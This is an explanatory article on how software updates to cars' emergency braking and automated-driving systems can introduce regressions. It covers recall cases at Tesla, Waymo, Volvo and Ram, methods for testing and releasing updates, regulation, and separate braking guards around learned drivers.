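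The main danger is to the car behind. If its driver is also travelling at 25 metres per second and takes 1.5 seconds to react, the two cars need a gap of 37.5 metres to avoid a collision when both brake equally hard to a stop. A brief false activation requires less room.

### Which tests could have caught the Tesla fault

The recall report shows that an update introduced the fault and that the fault was in the communication between the chips. The braking rule probably did not change, since the only correction Tesla describes is to that communication. It is not known whether the release also contained retrained networks.

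To find the fault, testers needed to put the car's actual computer into a low-power mode, wake it and then show it traffic whose speed they knew. A car has only a few such modes, so they could have tried every one. Repeating the tests of the braking code would not have found the fault, and replaying recorded drives through the perception networks would probably have missed it too if the test computer had been running continuously. Tesla's engineers reproduced the fault within a day of the first complaints, which suggests that the test was not especially difficult once they knew what to look for.

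Software inside the car might also have prevented some of the braking by rejecting impossible changes in speed. If a vehicle's reported speed falls from 25 to −5 metres per second between two images 0.05 seconds apart, the implied deceleration is 600 m/s², about 60 times what good brakes can achieve. But this check needs an earlier, correct speed for comparison, and there may not be one just after the chip has woken up.

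### Complaints after Tesla stopped using radar

In February 2022, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) opened an investigation into unexpected braking by Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The *ODI Resume* (2022) that opened the case records 354 complaints from the previous nine months. Drivers reported that their cars slowed sharply at highway speed, often several times in one trip.

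An obvious possible cause was Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data was consistent with that change, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the case in June 2026. In a typical complaint, the car lost 16 to 32 km/h within one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. A shadow can look like an object to a camera, but it does not reflect radar.

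This evidence suggests, but does not prove, that removing radar caused the braking. Complaints also rose with publicity, including news of recall 21V-846 and of the investigation itself. The most useful comparison would be between braking rates in otherwise similar cars with and without radar, but NHTSA's closing file does not contain those rates.

Later numbers are just as hard to interpret. Tesla released two updates in February and March 2022 to reduce unexpected braking. Reports of it eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may have worked, but some drivers may also have got used to the problem or stopped reporting it.

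The complaints concern adaptive cruise control and Tesla's other driver-assistance features, though they are often cited as evidence about AEB. NHTSA describes the alleged defect as separate from AEB, and the defect did not occur when those features were off. Cruise control has to adjust the car's speed early and often, so a perception error may slow the car even if it is too brief to trigger emergency braking.

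Engineers could have tested for this problem by driving cars that still had radar, running the camera-only software in the background, and examining every occasion when only one of the two systems would have braked. The routes would have had to include sunny highways with strong shadows. Since some drivers reported repeated braking in a single trip, a modest amount of driving in those conditions might have been enough to find it.

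By the time NHTSA closed its investigation, the agency and Tesla had received reports of 25,900 incidents, excluding duplicates, among 695,000 cars. None involved a crash. The agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but noted that it had not ruled out a defect.

### Waymo's new predictions and its old rule

In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles over a well-documented regression in how they responded to school buses. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) includes an unusually specific explanation from the company.

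Waymo's software already included a feature to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting Waymo car was blocking a school bus or another priority vehicle, and the older feature then made the car drive on.

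So an update introduced the fault, which arose when an existing rule used the new predictions. Waymo does not say whether the prediction method is a neural network, although companies commonly use one for prediction. The fault resembles the false-speed example, in which the rule stays the same and its input changes.

Waymo took much longer than Tesla to correct its fault. The new version was in wide use by mid-September, and fleet monitoring recorded the first known incident on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating why more cars were passing stopped buses. Waymo corrected the software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo may have taken longer partly because a Tesla driver notices a false activation immediately, whereas a passenger in a driverless taxi may not know that the car should have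 waited.

Measuring prediction accuracy would probably not have revealed the problem, because a method can be more accurate on average and still be wrong about a few buses. A better test would have been to run the old and new versions of the complete driving software through many simulated school-bus stops and check that the car stayed stopped until the bus retracted its stop arm. This requirement is as easy to write down as a braking threshold, though the software that must meet it is far more complicated.

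Waymo's correction made staying stopped for a school bus a higher priority than keeping out of its way. This is more robust than only improving the predictions, because a wrong prediction should no longer make the car leave. But Wilson reports that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the update and the recall, so either the correction was incomplete or there were other causes.

### Driverless-car recalls without a known regression

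Some faults that companies repair with updates were not caused by earlier updates. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water and slowed down but did not stop. Perception had therefore worked, and the fault was in the response. Engineers could have found it by giving the driving software a simulated flooded lane and checking whether it commanded a stop.

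Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and described the affected software as including versions going back to March 2022. That makes an old weakness more likely than a recent regression, although one of the updates since then could still have caused a regression. Waymo first kept its cars away from places and weather conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads.

The cause is less clear in a recall of 3,871 Waymo vehicles over freeway construction zones. On 18 May 2026, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes such incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a planning fault and the second a perception fault, but either may send a car along the same path through the cones.

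To tell whether perception or planning caused an incident, engineers can replay it and give the planning software a correct description of the construction zone. If the car still enters the zone, planning is at fault; otherwise, perception probably caused the incident. Waymo's June update changed both recognition and priorities, so one cannot tell from the remedy which cause was more common.

An update can also fail to fix a problem without creating a new one. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November 2026 to keep cars out of closed freeway lanes, but that three cars entered such lanes a few days later. This does not show that the update made the cars worse, since they might have entered the lanes with the old software too.

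### How a camera repair disabled Volvo's brakes

Conventional software can fail more seriously than any of the perception systems described so far. In 2025, Volvo sent some plug-in hybrid and electric cars an over-the-air update to fix a fault in their rear-view cameras. NHTSA traced a complete loss of braking to that update.

The Volvo fault affected cars coasting downhill in a mode that uses the electric motor to slow the car. If the driver did not touch the brake pedal for about a minute and a half, pressing it could then produce no brake pressure, without warning. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025) covers 11,469 cars and mentions three accidents, none with injuries. Volvo added that brake support functions would also be affected. Emergency braking may therefore have failed too, even if its perception and threshold were good.

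Volvo told NHTSA in an earlier version of the report that the fault came from version 3.5.14 of the brake module's software, released on 25 April 2025. Volvo received the first customer report on 13 May but could not reproduce the fault until 11 June. It warned owners the next day and launched a recall with corrected software on 16 June. A month later, about 1,000 cars still did not have it.

An update introduced this fault, and Volvo located it in ordinary brake software. It is unclear why a camera repair also changed the brake software. Carmakers often combine updates for several control units in one package, so the two changes may have been technically unrelated.

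A brake test lasting only a few seconds would have missed the problem. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 kilometres in 100 seconds, so testers would have needed a long hill or a simulator. According to Volvo (2025), the recall covered cars from model years 2020 to 2024 only if they had received a replacement brake module, so a test fleet of those older cars with their original modules could have passed every test.

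The time spent coasting is part of the system's internal state, like the low-power mode in the Tesla case. If the faulty code used a timer, an engineer who read the code could have tested the brakes just before and just after the timer reached its limit. This would have been much easier than testing every possible drive.

### Ram trucks and an ageing pedal sensor

In November 2026, Chrysler recalled 82,843 Ram 1500 Classic pickup trucks because of a software fault in their anti-lock brake module. Potter explains in *Chrysler Recalls 82,843 Ram 1500 Trucks Over Brake Software Bug* that the software does not adapt correctly when the reading from the brake-pedal sensor drifts over time. As a result, the brake lights can come on when nobody is braking, and the driver may be able to shift out of Park without pressing the pedal. The truck can also eventually lose stability control and forward-collision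 warning.

The company had recorded 6,001 warranty claims by October 2026, equal to about 7 per cent of the number of trucks, and one crash that may be connected to the fault. No published evidence suggests that an update introduced the fault. The recall covers trucks built between September 2022 and October 2024, so the fault was probably in their software when they left the factory. This case contrasts usefully with the Volvo case because a fault that develops with age is easily mistaken for the result of a recent update.

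A pedal sensor supplies a single number, so this part of the software should be about as easy to check as a braking threshold, provided the tests include sensor drift. On a new truck the sensor has not yet drifted, and the software may pass every test. Engineers could have connected the module to a simulated sensor and slowly shifted its resting value, reproducing years of ageing in a few minutes.

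### What recalls leave uncounted

Recalls show that updates can cause regressions, but not how often they do. Estimating the rate would require knowing how many updates carmakers released, what each one changed and how far cars drove with it. Recall reports do not include this information for updates that went well.

Recall records leave out many updates that went badly, because a company may decide that a fault is not a safety defect and correct it in the next version without a recall. In October 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not issued a recall when it updated Autopilot to detect emergency vehicles better, according to Claims Journal.

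Software in Zoox's robotaxis sometimes wrongly predicted a collision and braked too hard. According to NHTSA, Zoox had released a correction to all affected vehicles by November 2024, but it did not file a recall until March 2025. Zoox told the agency that in its preliminary view neither of its two braking issues was a defect, because they were unlikely to occur and not severe. It filed the recall voluntarily "in light of NHTSA's position". If NHTSA had been less persistent, the fault might never have appeared in the recall statistics.

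Recalls are also more likely to include faults that drivers notice quickly. If the 11,704 cars in the Tesla recall each drove 40 kilometres a day, together they covered about 470,000 kilometres a day. Suppose an update had raised their rate of false activations tenfold, from one per million kilometres to one per 100,000. The fleet would have had about five a day instead of one every two days, and few customers would have complained by the next morning.

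Missed activations are even harder to notice. If each car comes close to hitting a pedestrian once every 500,000 kilometres, the same fleet has about one such emergency a day. An update that makes AEB fail in an additional 5 per cent of these emergencies would cause one more missed activation about every three weeks. The driver will usually have no way of knowing that the previous version would have braked.

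## How a new software version is checked before and after release

Drivers rarely notice a missed activation, so a carmaker has to find most regressions of this kind before releasing an update. Developers usually start with stored tests and recorded drives, then use simulation and the test track, and then install the new version on a few cars before the rest. Two earlier examples show how these checks differ. One update lowers the braking rule's time limit *T* from 1.6 to 1.4 seconds, and the other retrains a network that finds pedestrians in camera images.

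### Fixed regression tests

The developers begin with tests whose correct results they already know. For the lower time limit, they can run all 500,000 combinations of distance and closing speed and confirm that the result changed only in the roughly 25,000 that fall between the old and new limits. They should run these tests on the car's actual computer so that they also find any extra delay.

Developers test a retrained network on labelled images and count fixes (images the old version got wrong and the new one gets right) and negative flips (the reverse). Teams often add an image to the collection because an earlier version got it wrong, so a good result on those images shows that old faults have not returned. But the collection may not include cases the old version always got right, such as a crouching person in a bright jacket, so developers also need a random sample of ordinary driving.

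### Replay of recorded drives

In replay, developers feed sensor data from real drives to the new version and record what it would have done. A new braking rule can run on stored lists of tracked objects, but a retrained network needs the original images. At 20 images per second, a camera like SMIRK's produces about 78 gigabytes an hour before compression. Lists of 20 objects, with five numbers for each object, take about 29 megabytes an hour at the same rate. A carmaker can therefore store many more hours of driving for testing rules than for testing networks.

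The errors that replay can reveal also depend on which recordings are used. If cars save data only when they brake hard, replay can reveal activations that the new version misses. It will reveal few new false activations, because those happen where the old version did not activate.

Replay becomes misleading once the new version would have acted differently, because the recording still shows the results of the old version's actions. Suppose a car approached a stopped van at 18 metres per second. The old rule triggered braking 28.8 metres from the van and, with the usual delay and a dry road, the car stopped 1.35 metres short. In the replay, the new rule triggers braking 0.2 seconds later, at 25.2 metres. The recording still ends with the car stopped short of the van, so the new version passes a test that requires only a braking command and no collision. On the road, the car with the new rule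 would have hit the van at 6 metres per second (22 km/h).

An engineer can correct this for the rule by recalculating the car's motion, much as Betschinske and Peters did to classify activations. For a network, the car would also have recorded different images. If one car brakes at 8 m/s² and another keeps its speed, they are 1 metre apart after half a second, 4 metres after one second and 16 metres after two. The images may also tilt, because braking pushes the car's nose down.

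New false activations cause a similar problem. Suppose the new network misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle and the old one did not. In the recording, the car passes the shadow without slowing, so the false object soon disappears. A car that had braked would have approached the shadow more slowly and might have kept braking for it. Replay is useful for finding the moment when the new version first acts differently, but it doesn't reliably show what would happen after that.

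### Closed-loop simulation

In closed-loop simulation, the new version controls a simulated car, and the simulator calculates new positions and images after every action. The car with the lower time limit hits the simulated van, so the version correctly fails the test.

The same version can pass a scenario in one run and fail it in the next, because developers deliberately vary the sensor noise and the behaviour of other road users, and parallel computing can add small unplanned differences. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian in 5 per cent of runs with the old network and 15 per cent with the new one. If developers run the scenario once with each version, there is an 81 per cent chance that both runs pass and they miss the regression. They would need about 140 runs with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

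Combining many scenarios does not remove this problem. If the old version has 20 collisions in 1,000 scenarios and the new one has 30, the difference is weak evidence that the new version is worse, because chance alone typically shifts the difference by about seven. To have the same 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the collision rate from 2 to 3 per cent, testers need about 3,800 scenarios per version.

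Developers can measure this variation by running the old version twice. Suppose 12 scenarios change from pass to fail and another 12 from fail to pass, even though the software is the same. If the new version then has 20 new failures and 12 fixes, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. Developers need more runs before they can call the difference a regression.

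They can also give both versions the same random numbers, so the simulated pedestrian steps out at the same moment in each run. This makes the comparison more sensitive until the two cars act differently and other road users respond differently to them. For the lower time limit, developers can switch off the random variation and get one exact answer. That answer is right only for the simulator's model of the car, and Prebet and colleagues found that even the "brake" command did not match its specification.

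### Track tests and silent running

A track test adds real brakes, tyres and sensors. A single approach at 18 metres per second, within the speed range of the stopped-car test in FMVSS 127, would show that the car with the lower time limit hits the dummy. Track tests are much less informative about the retrained network, because ten approaches to a pedestrian dummy without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent, and the dummy looks the same every time. These runs are mainly useful for checking that the new network works with the car's real cameras and that its results reach the brakes in time.

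In silent running, also known as shadow mode, the new version receives live sensor data in a car that the current version controls. The software logs the new version's braking commands without carrying them out. This tests the new version on current roads and in current weather without risk from its mistakes, provided the computer has enough spare capacity to run it without slowing the current one. As in replay, the log is unreliable after the new version's commands first differ from what the current version does.

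The amount of evidence from silent running depends on the number of cars. The table assumes that each car drives 40 kilometres a day and nearly hits a pedestrian once every 500,000 kilometres. The two targets, 3 million kilometres without a false activation and 300 emergencies without a miss, come from the earlier rule-of-three examples.

| Cars running the new version | Distance per day (km) | Time to drive 3 million km | Time to meet 300 emergencies |
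|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 75 days | About 10 years |
| 10,000 | 400,000 | 7.5 days | About 1 year |
| 1,000,000 | 40 million | Under 2 hours | About 4 days |

Developers can use a small fleet to check for false activations but not for missed ones. Even a large fleet may not reveal an emergency that both versions miss, unless the driver brakes hard or crashes and the car saves the data. For the lower time limit, the developers already know which hazards the new rule handles worse. They can use silent running to measure how much phantom braking the rule prevents and decide whether the update is worth having.

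### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

The carmaker then installs the update on a small share of its cars. A group of 10,000 cars, close to the number in Tesla's 2021 recall, is enough to reveal a sharp rise in false activations within days. It is far too small to reveal a modest rise in missed activations, and extending this first stage by a week would hardly help.

The first cars to receive a new version also have to be representative of the rest of the fleet, including in where they are driven. A first group driven only in a flat city would not have revealed Volvo's 2025 brake fault, which appeared only after a long coast downhill.

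A gradual release helps only if someone counts the events that would reveal a fault. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known school-bus incident only after the faulty version was in wide use.

Near misses can give an earlier warning than crashes because there are more of them. The European Commission tested several near-miss indicators on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary from GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked the crash as more dangerous 88 per cent of the time, and time to collision did so 83 per cent of the time. These indicators are harder to interpret after a change to the braking rule, because a car that deliberately brakes later will record more short times to collision whether or not it has more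 crashes.

If monitoring reveals a regression, the carmaker can roll back to the previous version, as Tesla did within two days in 2021. Rolling back the lower time limit means restoring a single number, while rolling back a retrained network means restoring both the old network and its confidence limit. Either rollback also brings back the faults that the update had fixed.

### How much old evidence carries over

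The proof of a braking rule can still hold after an update if the rule is unchanged and its inputs keep the same meaning and limits. Engineers can compare the old and new compiled files byte by byte to confirm that the instructions are identical. They then check that the units are the same and that the scan rate, longest delay and measurement errors are still within the limits used in the proof. If the longest delay has risen from 0.4 to 0.45 seconds, they only have to redo the stopping calculation.

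One UN working document treats a retrained network as a new system version, which needs fresh verification, validation and assessment, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The document also rules out systems that keep learning on the road. The technical case for this strict position is strong, because retraining can change the network's output for any image.

Repeating a test after a software update is easy with stored images, which a computer can process again, but much harder with road driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated a minimum distance of 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 4,500 cars, about the size of Waymo's, would take roughly 330 days to drive that far if each car covered 300 kilometres a day, and the developers could not update the software during that time. Crash statistics for driverless taxis instead combine years of driving with many versions, which in effect counts driving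 with old versions fully as evidence about the current one.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a less strict approach to approval, in which authorities would assess how a company manages its AI, including its data, model development, testing and change control. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the aim is to avoid AI tests for each product and re-approval of model updates. A company could still repeat all its own tests, but the authority would rely on evidence about the company's process. That evidence carries over from one network to the next, even though a sound process can still produce a network with dangerous negative flips.

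Comparing the two networks directly is a better basis for partial credit. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian,

new error rate = old error rate + negative flip rate − rate of fixes

Suppose a careful test has shown that the old network is wrong on 5 per cent of images. The developers run both networks on a million new, unlabelled images, and the answers differ on 20,000. People label only those, one image in fifty, and find 15,000 fixes and 5,000 negative flips. The new network's error rate is therefore 5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 4 per cent.

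The old network's measured error rate must also hold for the new images. If the first test contained mostly daylight images and the new collection is mostly night, the old network's error rate on the new images may be far above 5 per cent. Comparing the two networks would not reveal this, because both can miss the same pedestrians.

### What Waymo publishes about its criteria

*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises Waymo's description of how it decides that a driving system is ready. Waymo identifies hazards and sets acceptance criteria for things such as avoiding incidents, completing journeys and following driving rules. It checks whether the criteria are complete, then assesses whether the supporting arguments and evidence are credible. After release, it monitors the cars to find new hazards and gaps in its arguments.

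Such criteria still leave room for very different decisions about an update. Suppose a new version prevents 30 simulated collisions and causes 10 that the old one avoided. It passes if the criterion is fewer collisions overall, but fails if the criterion is no new collisions. The first criterion allows a carmaker to make one group of road users safer by putting another at greater risk, while the second could block an update that would save lives. A sensible compromise is to require an overall improvement, set separate limits for groups such as children and wheelchair users, and have engineers examine every new collision.

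### UN Regulation 156 and ISO 24089

UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates in countries that use type approval, where an authority approves a vehicle model before sale. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to prepare, check and deliver updates.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires the manufacturer to record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, and whether any approved system still meets its requirements. The manufacturer must also record confirmation that the update has passed verification and validation, and have a way to determine whether earlier test results still cover the changed vehicle. The regulation sets no miss rate or test distance for a perception network.

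An update can satisfy these requirements and still make a car worse. With *T* at 1.4 seconds, the car avoids a stopped vehicle from 58 km/h on a dry road, well above the 40 km/h that UN Regulation 152 requires. From 60 km/h, it would hit the vehicle at 12 km/h, and the regulation allows up to 35 km/h, so the manufacturer can correctly record that the car still meets the braking requirements. But from 65 km/h, the updated car hits the stopped vehicle at about 22 km/h, whereas the old version stopped in time.

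Regulation 156 also uses version identifiers called RXSWINs, where X is the number of another UN regulation. The identifier for emergency braking would be R152SWIN. An inspector can read it from the car to check which approved software is installed. If a car does not store identifiers, the manufacturer must declare the software versions to the authority and make them readable through the car's diagnostic port.

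Regulation 152 does not yet include these provisions. In September 2026, UN experts reviewed a proposal to add them to the emergency-braking rules and several other regulations, and they will return to it at their next session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026). An identifier is useful after a rollback or recall, but it does not show how well the manufacturer tested the software version it identifies.

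Manufacturers can organise much of this work with ISO 24089, a standard for software update engineering. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, names it as the closest standard to Regulation 156 in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Regulation 156 also requires that a car be able to return to its previous state if an update fails or stops partway, as UL's *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* explains. This does not protect against the regressions in this sequence, which come from software that installs correctly.

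The UN's statement about retraining is not yet binding. The UN group on AI in vehicles has only a draft of its reference document and has asked for time until June 2027 to deliver it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026).

### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal standards. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this with the European system, in which an authority must test and approve a vehicle before sale. A company in the United States can therefore release a retrained network without NHTSA's approval. The agency usually becomes involved only after complaints, crashes or a recall.

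Self-certification lets a company correct a dangerous fault within days, but the company also decides how much testing is enough. Type approval provides an outside check, although the lower time limit shows that this check may cover only part of a car's performance.

### New rules for automated driving

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved two sets of rules for cars that can drive themselves in at least some conditions. UN Regulation 185 is intended for countries with type approval and binds those that apply it. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to adopt, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. Ordinary emergency braking remains under its own regulations.

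Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. The global template has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA writes its own rule, a process Covington (2026) expects to be lengthy and uncertain. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance, and one proposed topic is monitoring and improving systems after release.

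Both UN documents rely mainly on a safety case, audits of the company's safety management and monitoring on the road. They include few fixed tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, be able to update the software, and report serious safety events to the authorities.

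This approach suits retrained networks better than a short list of track tests would, because an auditor can ask for flip counts, simulation results and evidence from silent running. But the auditor also needs to know how large a change must be to require a new assessment. "System updates and thresholds" is still a work item for the second phase of the rules. The group responsible for that phase first meets on 7 December 2026, and drafts are due by January 2029.

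The same list includes systems in which a single AI model handles the whole driving task. Japan has pointed out that failures in such systems can be hard to reproduce and trace to a cause. These systems also have no separate braking rule whose proof could still hold after an update.

China published a mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. TechNode lists its subjects as the driving task, interaction with people, notices to users, safety assurance and remote assistance, with no separate entry for software updates. Another mandatory standard, GB 44496-2024, covers software updates for vehicles in general.

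## Keeping a simple braking function separate from a learned driver

A car driven by a single AI model has no separate braking rule that engineers can verify, but developers can add one outside the model. The learned system still steers, accelerates and brakes. A small separate function, often called a guard, checks for an imminent collision and can brake but not steer or accelerate. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of cars with such learned drivers, finds that public evidence of their safety still consists mostly of benchmark scores. It predicts that practical systems will need some check of this kind while the car is driving.

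### Why evidence about the guard can survive an update

Suppose the guard uses its own radar to measure distance and closing speed, and brakes when the car is about to run out of room to stop. The stopping calculation does not depend on who or what is driving, so it still holds after developers retrain the learned driver, provided they leave the guard, its radar and the car's brakes unchanged.

Separation can also greatly reduce testing. Suppose the driver causes fewer than one emergency per 100,000 kilometres, and the guard fails in fewer than 1 per cent of them. The car would then crash less than once in 10 million kilometres. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take 30 million kilometres without a crash. Testing the two separately would take 300,000 kilometres in which the driver causes no emergency, and 300 emergencies in which the guard does not fail. After retraining the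 driver, the developers repeat only the 300,000 kilometres. This works only if the guard handles the new driver's emergencies as well as it handled those in the test.

A stronger guarantee is possible in principle. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that one limit on the risk can hold for every possible driver, even one that tries to defeat the guard. Their proof assumes that the guard's emergency response is itself safe, and it has four other main conditions:

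- The driver can control the car only through the guard.
- The guard never relaxes its check because the driver reports high confidence.
- The guard's error limits hold whatever the driver does. Limits measured on one driver's journeys may not.
- The guard's error rate covers everything it would allow at a given moment, not just one proposed action.

The last condition matters when a driver can make several proposals. If a guard wrongly accepts 5 per cent of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, a driver that makes ten unsafe proposals has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. With 50 proposals, the chance is 92 per cent. Designers of systems that choose among many possible paths need to account for this. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one such driver, which scores a fixed set of paths and takes the best one that passes a collision filter. A guard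 that decides from distance and closing speed alone avoids the problem, because the driver submits no proposals to it.

### Perception Simplex and its lidar detector

Even with a perfect braking rule, a simple braking function still has to detect the obstacle. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) built a braking function in which engineers can analyse both the detector and the braking rule. They had reviewed four fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In three, the software had not detected a vehicle or barrier in the car's path, and in the fourth it ignored a pedestrian after changing its classification of her.

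In one design, Baidu's Apollo 5.0 software drives the car and detects objects with neural networks, while a conventional lidar algorithm called Depth Clustering runs alongside it. Depth Clustering has no trained parts. It does not identify objects, because the car should avoid anything solid in its path.

The lidar's lasers sit one above another, each at a slightly different angle. In each direction, the algorithm calculates the slope from each measured point to the next, working upwards from the lowest. On a flat road the slope is zero. When a beam hits the back of a car, the slope rises sharply, and the algorithm marks an obstacle if the slope changes by more than 10 degrees.

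The algorithm is certain to detect a vertical surface if two beams hit it. If the slope from the last road point to the first obstacle point is *α*, and the slope between the two obstacle points is 90 degrees, then the slope changes first by *α* and then by 90 − *α*. One of these changes must be at least 45 degrees. Whether two beams hit the surface depends on its height, its distance and the angles of the lasers, so an engineer can calculate the lowest obstacle that the algorithm is certain to detect at any given distance. For the lidar in Waymo's public dataset, this height is below half a metre out to 75 metres. Bansal and colleagues first derived such limits in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022).

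The limits hold under three assumptions:

- Every beam that hits a solid surface within range returns a measurable echo. Fog, smoke, rain and very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can prevent this.
- The obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means about 17 centimetres at 75 metres.
- At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle. With Waymo's main lidar, this rules out anything closer than 6.7 metres, so other sensors have to cover that area.

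The detection range determines how fast the car may drive. If the car has *D* metres in which to stop, a deceleration of *a* and a delay of *L*, its highest safe speed is

*v*_max = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

This is the earlier stopping-distance formula solved for speed. Bansal and colleagues apply it to the back of a car, 0.75 metres high, with a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, and get 17.71 metres per second (64 km/h). That speed implies that their simulated lidar guarantees detection at only about 21 metres, although its nominal range is 100 metres.

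The delay is optimistic because detection alone took up to 0.038 seconds in the paper's measurements, and real brakes also need time to build up pressure. With the 0.4-second delay used earlier, the limit would be about 54 km/h.

Bad weather lowers the limit further. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. With their short delay, a range of 10 metres in haze would allow about 44 km/h. In dense fog the range would be one metre, but the lowest beam of the simulated lidar reaches the road 3.9 metres away, so the third assumption fails and there is no guarantee at any speed. The car also has to recognise how bad the weather is, which the researchers leave to other work.

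### How Perception Simplex performed

Bansal and colleagues ran the lidar algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled objects that posed a risk of collision. An automatic check counted 7,402 of them as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had detected these too. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or in the wrong place, and in ten the algorithm had split one vehicle in two.

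This agrees with the calculated limits, but it is weak statistical evidence because many of the labels show the same objects moments apart. If each scene counts as one trial, the upper confidence limit on the share of scenes with a missed object is about 17 per cent.

They also ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle, with starting speeds of 5 to 40 metres per second and distances of 10 to 100 metres. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from the neural network's output. At the three starting speeds below the limit of 17.71 metres per second, the guard then avoided every collision that immediate full braking would have avoided. At the other five, it did worse than immediate braking, as the theory allows.

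The guard brakes only for obstacles that the neural network has failed to report, so it does nothing if an update leaves detection intact but makes the planning software drive into a detected car. Bansal and colleagues chose this deliberately. If a deer jumps in front of the car, for example, hitting it may be better than a worse collision with other traffic, and the guard cannot judge which is better. Their guarantee therefore still holds with a new detection network, but it does not cover errors by a new planner. It also applies only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away.

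### A braking rule added to a learned driver in AlpaSim

In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) added a guard to a learned driver for a competition in AlpaSim, a simulator that recreates recorded drives. The driver uses images from a front camera to plan the car's acceleration and steering for the next 2.5 seconds. Without a guard, it often ran into slower or stationary vehicles. In 64 per cent of its frontal collisions, its last plan did not include slowing down.

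The guard takes the nearest detected object within 1.3 metres of either side of the planned path. From the distance *d* and closing speed *c*, it calculates the room left for braking, *m*, and the deceleration needed to stop within it:

*m* = *d* − 2.5 m − 0.4 s × *c*

required deceleration = *c*² / (2*m*)

The 2.5 metres are a safety gap and the 0.4 seconds allow for delay. The guard brakes if *m* is zero or less, or if the required deceleration exceeds 3 m/s². It then commands 1.2 times the required deceleration, kept between 3 and 8 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, braking starts about 23 metres from the object, or 2.3 seconds before impact. A milder rule stops the car from speeding up when the time to collision is below three seconds.

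Hiratsuka and colleagues ran the same 150 scenes twice with the guard and twice without it. With the guard, the mean score rose from 0.517 to 0.599 out of 1, and the average number of scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 34 to 11.

| Outcome (number of scenes) | Run 1, no guard | Run 1, guard | Run 2, no guard | Run 2, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | 35 | 12 | 33 | 10 |
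| Hit from behind | 15 | 25 | 15 | 23 |
| Left the road | 22 | 27 | 23 | 31 |
| Strayed too far from the recorded route | 12 | 11 | 8 | 13 |
| Too little progress | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Full score | 65 | 70 | 68 | 72 |

The fall in at-fault collisions is too large to be chance. The rise in the score is less certain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.023 to 0.143, and 41 scenes scored higher with the guard while 28 scored lower.

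The score also leaves out some of the harm from braking, because being hit from behind does not count as the car's fault and the scene keeps the points it has earned. If all collisions count equally, the average falls from 49 scenes to 35, a much smaller improvement than from 34 to 11. The simulator probably overstates the number of rear-end collisions, though. *Lao Siji* (2026), the report on another entry, explains that the other vehicles replay their recorded movements, so a following driver cannot react to the braking.

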